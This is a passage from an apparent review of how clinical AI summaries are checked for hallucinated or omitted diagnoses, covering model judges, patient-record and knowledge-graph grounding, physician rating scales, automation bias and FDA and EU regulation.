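*Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the rule for judging support matters. A language model wrote SOAP notes from 100 transcripts of medical consultations, and a model judge checked every claim in the notes twice. In the first check, the judge marked a claim as hallucinated if nobody had stated it in the conversation. In the second, it also accepted paraphrases, brand names for the same drug, and inferences that a trained clinician would reasonably draw, but it still marked claims as hallucinated if they contradicted the conversation or had no basis in it.

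The second check also used medical ontologies. For each claim, a program searched entries from SNOMED CT, the ICD-10 classification of diseases and lists of drug names, and added the relevant ones to the judge's prompt. An entry could show that Zestril is a brand name for lisinopril, for example. This is a sensible use of an ontology's synonyms and categories.

The average hallucination rate was 35.2% under the first, stricter judge and 9.1% under the second. Human annotators found 10.4%. In one consultation, a man described burning stomach pain after six months of daily ibuprofen, and his doctor ordered a test for the bacterium that causes ulcers. The strict judge marked "peptic ulcer disease" as a hallucination because the doctor never said those words, but the second judge accepted it.

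The fall from 35% to 9% shows that a strict rule can count good clinical reasoning as error. The ontologies' contribution to the fall is unclear because Vachhani and colleagues changed the prompt and added the retrieved entries at the same time.

It also doesn't show that the second judge was right about individual claims, because Vachhani and colleagues compare only average rates. If annotators rejected 104 of 1,000 claims, a judge that rejected 91 different ones would have nearly the same average without catching any of the 104. The judge's instructions also make hallucination "the verdict of last resort", so it first looks for every possible reason to accept a claim.

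The example Vachhani and colleagues print gives some reason for concern. The generated note describes the man as 54 years old, but the transcript never mentions his age. He said he had smoked for about fifteen years, which the note records as "15 pack-year". A pack-year is a pack a day for a year, and nobody asked how much he smoked. The paper does not assess either detail.

The second judge also accepted "in no acute distress" on the grounds that his vital signs were normal, although the transcript contains no vital signs. It accepted a possible specialist referral, which his doctor had not mentioned, because guidelines recommend one. Both judges rejected a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, but neither claim appears in the printed note.

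A lenient judge can accept unsupported claims even more easily in a diagnostic summary. For the woman with influenza, the judge could accept pulmonary embolism as a reasonable inference from a cough and a fast pulse, and a retrieved graph link between embolism and cough would make that mistake more likely. A study that uses such a judge should report the share of clinician-rejected claims that the judge also rejected.

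### Checking against the patient's own record

Many errors are easier to catch by checking the patient's record than by checking a medical ontology. *CuraView* (Ye, He et al., 2026) checks hospital discharge summaries using a separate graph for each patient. A language model turns the patient's diagnosis codes, drugs, laboratory results, vital signs and radiology reports into nodes and relations, such as a drug prescribed to the patient.

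The first graphs were poor. One patient's graph had 240 nodes in seven unconnected pieces. Ye and colleagues then told the model to group related laboratory values and to use a single node for the patient, which reduced the graph to 58 connected nodes. With the better graphs, the F-score for detecting errors rose from 0.553 to 0.791.

To check a sentence, the program retrieves the 20 most relevant nodes and their neighbours. A language model then compares the sentence with this evidence and gives it one of four grades. E1 means the record explicitly supports the sentence. E2 means the support is indirect, as when long-term use of metformin, a diabetes drug, supports a diagnosis of diabetes. E3 means the record contains no support, and E4 means the record contradicts the sentence.

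Ye and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on data from 200 patients and tested it on 1,103 sentences from 50 others. For the test, another program inserted errors into real discharge summaries, for example by changing "pneumonia" to "tuberculosis". The model found 90.9% of the contradictions, and 76.5% of the sentences it marked as contradictions were correct, for an F-score of 0.831. The same model without this training scored 0.554.

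Ye and colleagues also report scoring about 0.2 higher than two methods that do not use a graph. Most of that lead seems to come from the training. Those two methods used an untrained commercial model, Qwen3-Plus, and scored 0.639 and 0.631 on errors of all kinds. With the patient graphs, the same model scored 0.658, so the graphs added about 0.02.

The results are also much weaker for the errors that matter most here. When Ye and colleagues scored each type of error separately, the trained model's F-score was only 0.278 for wrong diagnoses and 0.111 for invented facts, probably partly because the model had to name the type of error as well as notice it.

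Most hallucinations in real summaries may be invented facts. Ye and colleagues ran the checker on summaries that Meditron-7B, a medical model, wrote for 25 patients. The checker marked 45 of 154 sentences as hallucinations and classified 38 of them as invented facts. No physician checked those results, so some of the 38 may be correct statements that the record supports only implicitly. In one test case, the checker marked a correct sentence about intravenous fluids as unsupported because the procedure records did not list the treatment.

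A check against the patient's record and a check against general medical knowledge can catch different mistakes. For the woman with influenza, they would probably give these results:

| Claim | Patient's own record | General medical graph |
|---|---|---|
| She has type 2 diabetes | Contradicted by her history and blood test | No evidence about her |
| She has a pulmonary embolism | No direct support | A link to cough makes it look reasonable |
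| Influenza A is a bacterium | Nothing to compare it with | Contradicted by the "is a" links |
| She has acute kidney injury | Creatinine results, but perhaps no diagnosis | A possible link between creatinine and kidney disease |

The last row needs both the record, for the two creatinine values, and general medical knowledge, to interpret the rise. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs contain only what is explicit in the records, and they propose adding UMLS, SNOMED CT and clinical guidelines.

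### Ratings by physicians and by models

Physicians remain the reference for judging summaries, but they also disagree with one another. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents PDSQI-9, an instrument for rating summaries that language models write from several clinical notes. Its nine items measure whether a summary is accurate, cited, comprehensible, organized, succinct, synthesized, thorough, useful and free of stigmatizing language. The "accurate" item covers unsupported diagnoses along with every other false statement, and the "thorough" item covers omissions.

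Seven physicians completed 779 evaluations of summaries from 200 patients' notes. The researchers had told some of the models to introduce errors so that the summaries would vary in quality. The ratings separated the best summaries from the worst, but this was an easy test because the worst came from weak models told to make mistakes. Longer notes led to lower thoroughness scores and more disagreement about thoroughness, so the scale is probably least reliable for patients with the longest histories.

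The main result is an intraclass correlation of 0.867, where 1 is perfect agreement. This number describes the average of several physicians' ratings, which is steadier than any one physician's. A standard formula converts it to the reliability of a single rater:

single rater = R / (k − (k − 1) × R)

Here R is the reliability of the average and k is the number of raters. With five raters, an R of 0.867 becomes a single-rater reliability of about 0.57. For the "accurate" item, 0.791 becomes 0.43. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was similarly low for that item (0.394). One reason is that most summaries scored 4 or 5 for accuracy, so the scores varied little between summaries.

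A study that uses PDSQI-9 to measure unsupported diagnoses needs several physicians per summary, and each rating took about ten minutes. The scale also rates the summary as a whole, so a score of 4 for accuracy does not show how many diagnoses were wrong, or whether the record contradicted them or merely failed to support them.

Language models can judge summaries much faster than physicians. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared several models' ratings of 40 summaries with physicians' PDSQI-9 ratings. The best model, GPT-o3-mini, reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818, and each summary took 22 seconds and cost about five cents. A panel of three models that discussed each summary did slightly worse, at 0.768.

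The study used a form of intraclass correlation that measures consistency, so it ignores a constant difference between raters. If physicians give three summaries 2, 3 and 4 points and the model gives them 3, 4 and 5, the consistency is perfect even though the model always scores one point too high. GPT-o3-mini tended to match the physicians' scores or exceed them by one point. Overscoring matters little for ranking two systems if it is the same for both, but it matters a lot when a hospital wants to know whether a summary is safe.

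They also tested the judge on 31 diagnostic summaries from ProbSum, where its intraclass correlation with human raters was 0.710. For these summaries, both the judge and the physicians could see the annotated reference list, so both may have marked down well-supported diagnoses missing from it, such as the anaemia in the example above. The validation covers specific models and prompts, and does not include GPT-5-mini, which produced the PDSQI-9 scores for *LogosKG*.

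Other comparisons give mixed results. In *Beyond the Individual* (2026), physicians' scores for generated clinical notes correlated with a model judge's at 0.664 to 0.862 on one dataset, depending on the rubric. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites less favourable studies. In one, ratings from more than 400 physicians differed substantially from AI evaluators' ratings of the same cases. In another, the best of five model judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. *AI Consilium* therefore recommends validating a judge separately for each criterion. For diagnostic summaries, this means testing whether the judge finds the same unsupported diagnoses as clinicians, because a high average across nine items could come mostly from items like organization.

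### Grading errors by severity

Counting errors gives a missed kidney injury the same weight as a missed case of mild acne. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to classify errors in AI-written clinical notes and assess the harm each could cause. Clinicians applied it to 12,999 sentences from 18 versions of a note-writing system. Asgari and colleagues found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. According to Ye and colleagues, who cite the framework, 44% of the hallucinations were critical errors.

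The low rate per sentence makes the risk per patient look smaller than it is. If a note has 20 sentences and each has an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, the chance of at least one in the note is 1 − 0.9853²⁰, or about 26%. If 44% of hallucinations are critical, about one note in eight would contain a critical one. Errors per note are the more useful measure because a doctor reads the whole note.

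Grading severity also lets researchers see whether a change to the system removes serious errors or only trivial ones. Asgari and colleagues revised their prompts and workflow until major errors fell below the rates that earlier studies had reported for human note-takers. Few other studies grade severity. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries, only one of which analysed the risks to patient safety.

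### A comparison with and without a graph

Few studies have measured hallucinations in the same system with and without a knowledge graph. Wu, Ai and Wu (2026) did so in *HalluciGuard-eye*, but for eye images instead of clinical notes. Their system describes photographs and scans of the retina and grades diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. They built its graph of 47,832 concepts and 156,294 relations from guidelines, classification systems and medical literature.

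The system uses retrieved parts of the graph while it writes five candidate answers, and then keeps the one with the highest score:

score = log P + 0.3 × image match + 0.4 × graph match

P is the probability that the language model gives the answer, and the two matches measure how well the answer fits the image and the graph. On a set of retinal photographs, 22.2% of the system's answers contained at least one hallucination, compared with 29.8% when Wu and colleagues removed the graph.

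This looks like the right experiment, but the definition of a hallucination makes it partly circular. A claim counted as hallucinated only if it matched the image poorly and no path in the graph supported it. The system favours answers that match the graph, and a claim that the graph supports is never counted as hallucinated. For example, diabetic retinopathy often causes microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the retina. If the system reports microaneurysms that a patient doesn't have, a path from the disease to microaneurysms could keep this error from being counted.

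When Wu and colleagues hid the relations of rare and recently added concepts, the rate rose to 32.1%, higher than with no graph. The system may have written worse answers, or the scoring may just have had fewer paths for confirming that its answers were supported.

Other results do not depend on the graph in this way. The system's AUROC for grading retinopathy, measured against existing grades for the photographs, was 0.951 with the graph and 0.917 without it. Five ophthalmologists also rated 200 answers from each of four systems. They gave this system an average of 4.26 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.72 for the next best. They also recorded whether each answer contained unsupported claims, which is close to what grounding research needs to measure, but the published results give only average ratings on the five-point scale. The comparison did not include a version of this system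 without its graph.

The evidence suggests that the graph improved grading, but it is unclear how much it reduced invented findings. Neither result applies directly to clinical notes, where a model has to combine many findings and names several diagnoses at once.

### An experiment on clinical notes

The experiment that would settle the dispute has one language model write diagnostic summaries of the same notes under three conditions: alone, with a second attempt but no graph, and with the graph. The second condition separates the effect of the graph from the effect of a second attempt.

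Before seeing any summary, clinicians read each patient's record up to that day and write their own list of active diagnoses. The researchers then merge the diagnoses from the three summaries, word each one consistently, and shuffle them. Otherwise, official UMLS names could reveal which diagnoses came from the graph. For each diagnosis, two clinicians independently decide whether the record supports it, contradicts it or fails to justify it, and how much harm an error could do. A third clinician settles disagreements. The clinicians read the model's explanations only after this, to look for false medical claims.

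The main results are the average numbers of unsupported diagnoses and omissions per note in each condition. Both are necessary because a filter can reduce unsupported diagnoses while increasing omissions. The researchers should break down both averages by severity.

The study would need more notes than the 92 that DR.KNOWS's reviewers read. If errors occur independently, the number of notes needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference is roughly

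n = 7.84 × (a + b) / (a − b)²

where a and b are the average numbers of unsupported diagnoses per note without and with the graph. Croxford and colleagues' 2024 ratings suggest a value of about 0.2 for a, if only implausible diagnoses count. Halving that rate to 0.1 would take about 235 notes to detect, and reducing it to 0.15 would take about 1,100. With 92 notes, a study could reliably detect only a fall to about 0.05. A stricter standard of support would find more errors per note and so need fewer notes. At ten minutes per note, two clinicians would need about 80 hours in total to read 235 notes.

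## Risks to patients that grounding leaves in place

Even if such an experiment showed that a graph halves the number of unsupported diagnoses, a hospital would still have to decide whether the summaries are safe enough to use. That depends on how much harm the remaining errors do and on how often doctors notice them in time.

### The cost of an omission and of a false diagnosis

Either error could harm the invented woman with influenza. If the summary leaves out her kidney injury, the next doctor may give her ibuprofen for the fever, which can damage her kidneys further, or a full dose of a drug that her kidneys can no longer clear. If the summary wrongly includes a pulmonary embolism, she may get a CT scan with contrast dye and a high dose of blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding. The two errors would be worse together, because doctors are cautious about giving contrast dye to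 patients whose kidneys are failing, but a doctor who relied on this summary might not think to check her kidney function.

Similar mistakes have occurred with real patients. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports 147 comments from ten physicians on a summary tool built into their record system. One summary changed a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, from "moderate" to "severe", which could lead a doctor to consider replacing the valve too early. The co-founder of a medical AI company told MDedge about summaries that listed no known drug allergies for patients who had some.

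A doctor can see and question a false diagnosis on the list, but can notice an omission only by already knowing the patient or reading the notes that the summary was supposed to replace. The ten physicians reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information.

The *LogosKG* filter deleted roughly nine off-list diagnoses for every correct one. If losing a correct diagnosis does, on average, more than nine times as much harm as keeping a wrong one, such a filter makes the summaries more dangerous. The ratio of harms surely varies by disease, since a false diagnosis of embolism is probably worse than a missed case of long-standing hypertension. Marking a doubtful diagnosis would therefore be safer than deleting it.

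### Rare diseases, new diseases and unusual patients

A filter is also more likely to keep diseases that have many links in the graph. Suppose a patient has three findings caused by a disease, and the graph contains a link between the disease and each finding with probability c. If the links are independent, then

chance that the filter keeps the diagnosis = 1 − (1 − c)³

For a common, well-described disease with c = 0.5, the filter would have an 88% chance of keeping the correct diagnosis. For a rare disease with c = 0.1, the chance would be 27%, so the filter would delete the correct diagnosis for nearly three out of four patients. These values of c are invented, but in the symptom graph that Abbasian and colleagues took from UMLS, more than a third of the diagnoses had no linked symptoms. The filter would keep wrong diagnoses of common diseases more often, because those diseases have links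 to many findings.

New diseases are an extreme case. A graph released in 2019 has no concept for COVID-19, so a filter using that graph would delete every correct diagnosis of the disease and might well keep a false diagnosis of influenza. Developers can reduce this problem by updating the graph, but hospitals also need to know which release a system uses, and most of the UMLS studies that Zeng and colleagues reviewed did not state the release.

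Retrieval can have the opposite effect, because it adds information instead of deleting diagnoses. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a program that retrieves passages about skin diseases from guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. On questions about cases published after the models' training, retrieval raised accuracy on rare and genetic diseases by up to 26 points, depending on the model, but GPT-5, the strongest model, gained only 3.4 points across all diseases. These results cover only the 44% of questions for which CORA classified the retrieved evidence as sufficient.

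Language models can also suggest rare diagnoses without any retrieval. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases, but did not help specialists. A filter that deleted rare diseases from such a list would remove suggestions that help less experienced physicians.

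Checking diagnoses against a graph can cause errors for patients with unusual symptoms as well as those with unusual diseases. Women having a heart attack are more likely than men to have symptoms such as nausea, sometimes without chest pain. If the graph links heart attacks only to the classic symptoms, a filter that removes unsupported diagnoses will delete a larger share of correct heart attack diagnoses for women than for men.

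Criteria with fixed thresholds can fail in a similar way. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an evaluation of an AI tool in Kenyan clinics, reports that the tool wrongly flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal. Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level, where that reading is normal. The tool apparently did not use a graph, but a graph of criteria written for hospitals at sea level would lead to the same mistake.

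Some of the bias comes from the language model. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports a trial of an AI scribe in which 16% of the staff surveyed had noticed bias in its notes, which sometimes leaned towards particular diagnoses and their typical features. A graph of textbook associations could easily strengthen that tendency.

### Errors that enter the record

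Doctors often reuse text from earlier notes, so a diagnosis in one summary can spread to later ones. Suppose the false embolism passes the filter on Monday because the graph links it to cough, and the doctor copies it into Tuesday's note. On Tuesday the filter keeps the diagnosis because the linker finds "pulmonary embolism" in the note itself. A checker that compares the summary with the patient's own record, such as *CuraView*, might now also find explicit support. The diagnosis looks better supported than it did on Monday, although nobody has learned anything new about the patient.

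Language models do not reliably prevent this. HIT Consultant (2026) reports research at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, in which AI systems often accepted false medical statements written in confident clinical language. The report warns that a summary tool could repeat and amplify a mistake by a doctor or an earlier AI summary.

A program could limit the problem by tracing each diagnosis back to its first appearance in the record. It could then count test results and examinations as evidence and ignore earlier summaries.

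### How AI advice and explanations affect doctors' decisions

Hospitals mostly rely on doctors to catch the errors that remain. In experiments, doctors have often followed wrong advice from an AI system, a tendency known as automation bias.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. These physicians averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given correct advice. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, physicians lost about 23 points on the cases where the advice was wrong.

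Experience somewhat limits the effect of wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

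These doctors saw little evidence for the recommendations. Graph paths are meant to help doctors recognise a bad diagnosis by showing them the evidence for it, and the CORA study tested a similar approach that used citations instead. Chanda and colleagues asked 46 physicians 16 questions each about skin diseases. The physicians first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answers.

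Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the physicians' reactions to right and wrong answers from CORA differed a lot depending on the citations:

| Situation | Physician judged a citation supportive | Physician judged no citation supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

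When CORA was wrong, physicians changed 17 answers from right to wrong, and in 15 of those cases the physician had judged that a citation supported CORA's answer. The numbers are small and the comparison isn't randomised. Physicians who found an answer convincing for other reasons may also have rated its sources more generously. Still, citations that seemed to support a wrong answer evidently did not protect physicians from accepting it.

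A graph path could mislead a doctor in the same way. Suppose the summary lists pulmonary embolism for the woman with influenza, with the path "cough, symptom of, pulmonary embolism". The path is correct, so a doctor who checks it may conclude that the diagnosis has been checked too, although the path is only a general fact. The path could be even more misleading than a citation, because it leaves out the usual signs of a clot, which the woman lacks and a textbook passage on embolism would probably mention. This is a prediction, since none of these experiments used paths from a medical graph.

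Other research also suggests caution about explanations. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Biased AI predictions with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that almost all kinds of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong.

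The best evidence for explanations is a randomised experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with images. One group worked alone, and the others received either a diagnosis from GPT-4, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone, and the list raised it by only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

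The list also misled radiologists most when GPT-4 was wrong. They gave the list's incorrect first diagnosis in 63–80% of cases, compared with about 30% when they saw step-by-step reasoning. This is worrying for diagnostic summaries, which are also lists, although a summary names a patient's several problems, while the radiologists' lists gave competing explanations for a single problem.

It is hard to know how much of the difference came from the format. GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, so one or two misleading cases could have changed the percentages a lot. Its first diagnosis was also right more often with step-by-step reasoning (80%) than with the list (65%). But the result fits the CORA study reasonably well if the useful part of an explanation is the part about the patient. Unlike a bare path, reasoning that works through a patient's findings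 gives a doctor something specific to disagree with.

Warnings may help doctors more than justifications do. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw a traffic light and a score for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models, and a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The trial tested the reminder and the traffic light together, so their separate effects are unknown, but a similar display could show doctors which diagnoses lack support in the graph or the record, without deleting anything.

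### How many errors doctors catch in practice

The first studies of real summaries found many errors. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) tested GPT-4, which is now long out of date, on 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Hallucinations appeared in 42% of its summaries, and 47% omitted relevant information. Some of the hallucinations resulted from the test itself, because in 15 instances the model filled in words that the researchers had redacted. Reviewers rated the potential harm of the errors at 0.57 out of 7 on average, and only three errors had the potential for permanent harm or worse.

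Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a newer evaluation, a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues, of a generative tool inside Epic, a widely used hospital record system. The preprint covers 706 summaries from seven hospitals. A program split 671 of these into 40,452 separate statements and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations. The 12% in the headline is therefore a share of statements, and it averages about seven flagged statements per summary. The figure doesn't show how many of them were diagnoses or how harmful they were.

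The measured rate is also uncertain. The researchers compared the program with physicians on only five summaries, and the two disagreed about nine of 295 statements. If all nine disagreements were in the same direction, the true rate could be about three percentage points higher or lower.

On average, the tool used only 5.8% of each patient's notes. Hospital notes often repeat one another, so it probably missed less than that suggests, but a diagnosis that appears only in an unread note cannot appear in the summary. Grounding in a medical graph would not recover it, because the missing information is about the patient. In a survey, 45.9% of clinicians were comfortable relying on the tool's output with little verification, even though the summaries had about seven flagged statements each.

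The best direct evidence on which AI errors doctors catch comes from a trial in a children's emergency department. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the trial randomised 153 children to conventional discharge documents or to documents that a language model drafted and a doctor reviewed. The researchers analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts and removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions, but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly.

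A doctor who has just seen the child can spot an invented statement more easily than a wrongly expanded abbreviation, perhaps because the wrong expansion looks like a small matter of wording. But it can still change a diagnosis. In the Kenyan clinics, the AI tool expanded "FGC" (fair general condition) to "female genital circumcision". A concept linker could make the same mistake with local shorthand.

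The headline of Yesil's article overstates the danger, however. None of the 117 final records had an error that reviewers considered serious. With only 58 AI drafts, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, so the trial was too small to show that serious errors are rare.

Doctors also seem to edit AI drafts less than they should. The Becker's Hospital Review article *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot on 100 hospital admissions in New York. Residents (doctors in training) changed a smaller share of the AI summaries than of the physician-written ones, yet senior physicians then found more inaccuracies in the AI summaries.

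Clinicians' summaries contain errors too, so AI summaries should be judged against those rather than against perfection. In a comparison of 100 hospital stays reported by Healthcare Innovation, AI summaries had more omissions and inaccuracies than physicians' summaries, but both were equally likely to contain hallucinations. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries?* reports that twelve doctors, who did not know which summaries came from GPT-4o-mini, approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, and 70% of those written by clinicians. Approval is a weaker test than a count of errors, though, because the doctors in the children's emergency department also approved most of the wrong abbreviations.

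A knowledge graph cannot address the causes of many omissions. Stanford (2026) ran a ten-week pilot in which 11 hospital physicians received AI drafts of their patients' discharge summaries by email every morning. According to epocrates, missing information was the most common problem (25%), then factual mistakes (20%), and invented content was rare (2%). Many of the missing items were events that happened after the program wrote its overnight draft, or laboratory data stored outside the notes.

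A low rate of invented content also does not guarantee safe advice. In Kenya, physicians found hallucinations in 50 of 1,469 AI responses (3.4%) and actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). At least 65 of the harmful responses therefore contained no hallucination, and a check for unsupported statements would have missed them.

### Whether a graph path meets the legal standard for review

US law gives developers a reason to show the evidence for a diagnosis. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains that the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The agency issued the current version on 29 January 2026, replacing one from earlier that month.

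To qualify for the exclusion, software must meet several conditions. The one that matters most for grounding is that the software must enable a clinician to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on them to diagnose or treat a patient (*A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, from the US law firm Haynes Boone). According to the National Law Review, the FDA recommends that the software give clinicians relevant information about the patient, including what is unknown, and a plain description of how the algorithm works.

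A path from a general graph probably meets this condition only in part, because it contains almost nothing about the individual patient. A DiReCT-style explanation would come much closer, because it pairs diagnostic criteria with passages from the note.

The path may also not be the real basis for the diagnosis. In the DR.KNOWS tests, ChatGPT mentioned the paths for only about a third of the notes. With graph filtering, the path explains why the program kept a diagnosis but not why the model proposed it. A doctor shown such a path as the basis for the diagnosis would review the wrong thing.

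According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA holds that clinicians may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation independently if the software is for time-critical decisions. The guidance doesn't define "time-critical". A summary tool for intensive care, where the ProbSum notes come from, could therefore count as a medical device however well it explains its diagnoses, and the FDA could then require evidence that it is safe.

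Hospitals may have less information about such tools in future. Becker's Hospital Review reports that a recent US federal rule removed some disclosure requirements for certified health record systems, although Epic said it would continue to give its customers documentation about its AI.

The European Union has no equivalent exclusion for software that lets a doctor review its reasoning. Under Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in risk class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before it goes on the market. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also treats such devices as high-risk and requires developers to design them so that the people who oversee them can remain aware of automation bias. A developer who relied on graph paths to meet that requirement would need to show that the paths make doctors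 more likely to reject a wrong diagnosis, but the CORA results suggest that the paths could make doctors less likely to do so.
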